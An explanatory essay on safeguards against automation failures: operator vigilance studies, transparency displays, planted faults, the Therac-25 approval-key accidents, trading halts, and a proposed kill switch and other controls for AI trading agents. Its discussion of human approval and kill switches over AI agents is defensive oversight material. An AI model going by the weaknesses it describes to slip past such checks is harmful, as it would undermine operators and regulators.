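Firms and regulators can limit the damage from a failure even though nobody yet knows how much AI agents will trade. Some safeguards act on the operator loop by keeping people attentive and able to take over. Others act on the interaction loop by making automated actors respond less strongly or less similarly. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards only in simulations, and they usually measured one step, such as how many faults people notice, rather than whether serious failures become rarer or smaller.

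### Giving people the task back

Briefly returning an automated task to people can help them catch more of the automation's failures afterwards. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's (1996) *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, participants steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation for three half-hour sessions while software watched the engine. For the first session and a half, every group caught few of the software's failures. Some participants then had to watch the engine themselves for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures after the software took over again. Returning the task only to people who had been monitoring poorly also worked, and it spares everyone else the interruption. But the experiment ended after another 40 minutes of automation, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

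Switching between manual and automatic control could itself cause errors. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 18 people who alternated between the two on one task in ten-minute blocks. They found no lasting drop in performance after people returned to manual control, though with six people per task they could have missed a moderate one. In a second experiment, they shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who were used to consistent automation caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people whose automation had varied. This suggests that people should practise manual control before a failure, because a sudden return to it may not fully restore their attention.

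Timing the switches between manual and automatic control to match a person's brain activity may add little benefit. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, switched a steering task between the two modes according to students' brain signals. Other students got the same switches at the same moments, regardless of their own brain activity, and the two groups did not perform significantly differently. This isn't evidence against switching itself, because both groups switched equally often. When students had to press a button for each ten seconds of automation, they reported a higher workload and did worse on one of their other tasks.

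In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 US Army aviators several simultaneous tasks and used software to estimate their workload. The aviators understood the situation better when handovers were voluntary than when the software forced them. Perhaps consenting to a handover takes less effort than deciding every few seconds whether to ask for one.

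Airlines can give pilots practice on ordinary flights or in simulators. Pilots may hold their speed and course less precisely by hand, so airlines have reason to choose quiet conditions for practice on ordinary flights. But the 747 pilots in the NASA study had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well and struggled with navigation and faulty instruments. Flying a clear approach by hand would do little to help with either problem. Simulator sessions with unfamiliar faults would do more, but they take pilots off the schedule.

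### Showing what the automation is doing

Operators may also catch more failures if they can see the information behind the automation's advice. Trapsilawati, Chen and Wickens (2021) studied this in air traffic control in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*. They added a side view of aircraft altitudes to the ordinary radar display, which shows aircraft from above.

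Wickens's talk on this research, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), describes a study of 48 participants with air traffic control experience. Software gave them correct advice on keeping aircraft apart, then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft into conflict with another. Some participants also had a side view. Those without it did much worse at this first failure than they had with correct advice. The side view greatly reduced that drop in performance and slightly improved routine performance.

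In the Army study, by contrast, displays that showed the automation's state and reasoning raised the aviators' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. The side view gave controllers facts about the aircraft that they needed anyway, whereas the Army display may have given busy pilots more to read. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such explanations only on demand or in selected phases of flight.

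Most other experiments support transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, describes some in which transparency helped people accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports faster and more accurate decisions, but no gain in accuracy from showing how confident the automation was. Designers have to be careful about what they show with language models, because citations made wrong medical advice more persuasive, and an explanation from the model that made an error may repeat the error. Independent evidence, such as a separate altitude reading, is a better check.

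Designers can also automate less, though this would usually mean giving up some of the benefit of automation in routine work. In an air traffic simulation reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts that the software had missed.

### Planting faults

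People stop checking partly because they rarely find anything. Managers could plant harmless faults for them to find, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. An experiment with AI coding agents gives some idea of how long the effect on checking might last, although it did not test planted faults as a safeguard.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault. Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

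Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If attention fades this quickly, managers who plant faults to keep people alert would have to do so often. Feedback may help more. After participants saw how their solutions to three tasks had performed, the share of hidden faults they caught rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of the gain.

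Frequent planted faults also make people spend more time checking. In the earlier invented example, the more reliable machine fails once in 100,000 hours, and the best interval between checks is 20 hours. If managers plant a fault every 1,000 hours and operators take each one as seriously as a real failure, they will check about every two hours. An average real failure will then last one hour instead of ten, which saves 4,500 units of damage. But the extra checks cost 0.45 units an hour, or 45,000 units for every real failure. Planting faults is worthwhile here only if shortening a failure saves at least ten times as much as the example assumes. That could be true of a power grid, where a fault can spread unnoticed.

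### Why human approval can fail

Requiring a person to approve each step may not force a review, because approval can become a habit. This happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

When the machine detected a problem it classed as minor, it paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed. It allowed this five times before requiring a full reset. According to *The Operator Interface*, an account of the machine's controls, some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety.

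*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. She was practised and worked so fast that the software missed part of the correction. The machine fired, paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and it fired again. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same bug gave another patient at the centre a fatal overdose.

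The operator had stopped treating the messages as warnings, but more care might not have saved the first patient. The display suggested too little radiation, and her training had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible. Investigating every pause would also have taken a lot of time. If an operator has 20 pauses a day and spends ten minutes on each, that adds up to more than three hours. Without a way to tell dangerous pauses from harmless ones, a clinic can hardly expect operators to treat every pause as an emergency.

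The Therac-20, an older model than the Therac-25, had the same bug, but independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. Students in Chicago who triggered the bug only blew fuses and tripped breakers. Making it impossible for an AI agent to delete a live system is a safeguard like those circuits. Asking an engineer to approve hundreds of the agent's changes a day is more like relying on the "P" key, which Therac-25 operators pressed to resume treatment after an error. Breeden said in her June 2026 speech that having a person in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. Companies can save human approval for rare, serious decisions and give the approver evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

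### Halting a falling market

A trading halt interrupts the interaction loop and gives buyers time to return, as the five-second pause in E-mini futures probably did in 2010. But people who need to sell can't do so during a long halt, and if they expect one, they may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this rush the magnet effect.

Suppose a trader who waits gains g if the market stays open but loses c if it halts, and the chance of a halt is p. Selling immediately is better when pc is greater than (1 − p)g, which means when

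p > g / (g + c)

If g is 1 and c is 4, the trader sells once the chance of a halt exceeds 20%. Each sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. If a short pause lowers c to 0.5, the threshold rises to 67%, and far fewer traders would rush to sell.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies' shares, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on 4 January and again on 7 January. The second time, the market reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of reopening and had traded for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening, amid concern that it had hastened the selling.

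The breaker's design made a rush to sell likely. After the first halt, the market was only two percentage points from a second limit that would stop investors selling until the next day. US limits are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the US market halted at 7% on four days and did not reach 13% on any of them. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two markets fell for different reasons. Chinese investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares fell about another 5% on 11 January, when the breaker was no longer in force, so the breaker cannot explain all the selling.

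### The missing design for a kill switch

Breeden suggested that the Bank of England could explore circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not say how they would work. Three months earlier, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) had suggested exploring how AI agents' goals could take account of public policy objectives, but had not mentioned kill switches.

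A kill switch could stop all trading, as a circuit breaker does, or only trading by AI agents. The narrower version might leave more of the market working, but it could also remove buyers. Suppose a market has orders to sell 100 shares and buy 80, and AI agents placed the orders for 40 of the shares being sold and 50 of those being bought. Switching off the agents leaves orders to sell 60 shares and buy 30, so the shortfall in buy orders grows from 20 shares to 30. This is a real possibility, because language models in the Federal Reserve experiment tended to trade against the trend.

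Regulators would also have to identify the agents' orders, including those that a person places on an agent's advice. They would have to decide who can use the switch and on what evidence, and who takes over the agents' unfinished trades. Stopping Knight Capital's software sooner would have reduced the firm's losses, but someone would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought. A switch that stopped an agent halfway through a pair of balancing trades could leave the agent's owner with more risk than before.

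### Changing how AI agents trade

Regulators could instead make a rush to sell less likely. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested several ways of doing this in a simulation of AI agents that manage ordinary clients' savings. The agents trade 20 large US stocks, with underlying returns drawn from 1990–2022 data. In the main version, they manage 5% of the market, and one company supplies the model for 80.5% of them. The agents' assessments of stocks partly overlap even when their models come from different suppliers.

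The agents also follow automatic rules. Half of them cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve theirs when a client's portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak. They trade immediately, and clients consult them more after large market moves. Price impact grows with the square root of the outstanding order imbalance, so doubling the imbalance increases the impact by about 41%.

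Kohli's main measure is a five-day market fall so large that the agents' trading causes a worse one only 1% of the time. This fall is 0.62% if agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The table shows how much each change alters the fall when agents manage 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the market-wide fall | Cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers of AI models | +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero | No measurable effect on clients |
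| Much more personalised advice | +6% | Clients gain 0.41% a year |
| Large random differences in agents' opinions | +12% | Clients lose 2.26% a year |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | Clients gain 0.40% a year |
| Different risk limits for different agents | −52% | No measurable effect on clients |
| Cap on agents' total trading when it surges | −35% | Cap applies on 14.6% of days |
| Slower trades, varied limits and the cap together | −63% | Cap applies on 0.7% of days |

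If the last three changes worked independently, together they would cut the fall by 76% (1 − 0.76 × 0.48 × 0.65). The combination cut it by less, so their effects partly overlap. Under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, the combination reduced the fall by 59–70%. Its effect on clients' risk-adjusted returns varied widely in those runs and was never distinguishable from zero.

Diversifying the agents' opinions did little because opinions mainly moved money between stocks. An agent that liked one company bought its shares and sold another's, so the overall market barely moved. The automatic rules, however, made many agents sell everything at once. Spreading trades over several days reduced the feedback gain because each day's orders were smaller. It also added delay, which destabilised the devices in the earlier worked example, but in this model the smaller orders mattered more.

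The most useful change depends on the rule the agents follow. When all agents had volatility targets, varying the targets and related settings cut the fall by 65%, while slowing trading cut it by 19%. When all agents sold after losses, slowing trading cut the fall by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

A variety of suppliers still helps if one fails. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the error affected only the dominant supplier, but by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal suppliers. Diversity gave no protection when every supplier made the same error. The market then fell about 1.2% either way, but the three trading changes together roughly halved the fall.

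The finding about diversity therefore depends on what the agents disagree about. In the main simulation, they mostly disagree about which shares to prefer. Real language models might disagree about whether to own shares at all, and then a wider range of opinions could leave more buyers in a crash. Kohli's agents also follow fixed rules instead of using language models, and the simulation has no traders who look for bargains or sell ahead of the agents. Such traders could make the falls smaller or larger than the model predicts.

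The cap would also require competing firms to pool data on their trades. Kohli proposes adding up the firms' totals with random noise so that nobody can identify a client. In the simulation, this worked well with a million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

### Paying for safeguards in ordinary years

Slower trading may pay for itself, but most safeguards cost money every year to prevent a loss that may never come. Suppose a standby system costs 10 units a year and would prevent 1,000 units of damage in a failure that has a 2% chance of happening each year. It prevents 20 units of damage a year on average, so it is worth buying. But if 70% of the damage falls on other people, the owner saves only 6 units a year and has no financial reason to buy it. Breeden asks whether regulators should require key firms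 to have completely separate backup systems, or ways for one institution to take over another's basic functions.

Using different base models can reduce the capital a firm needs to hold against losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a firm with 256 AI agents, which needs $153 of capital per agent if their failures are independent and $782 if they share one base model. These figures cover the firm's own losses, not a market-wide fall, so they don't contradict Kohli. The firm would probably save less than they imply, because it would have to test and maintain several models, and errors are correlated across real language models.

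Stopping automation is a simple safeguard only where the system is safe once stopped. A radiation machine does no immediate harm with its beam off, and a market can usually survive a short pause. But an aircraft has to keep flying, and on Flight 447 the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly in a situation they had not trained for. Operators also could not do the job of a power grid's governors by hand. Waymo's cars could stop, but some blocked the road. In such cases, a kill switch needs to transfer control to a backup, such as a simpler controller that can keep the system running at reduced output. Engineers would have to test that controller regularly and build it separately, because a copy of the same software could fail in the same way.
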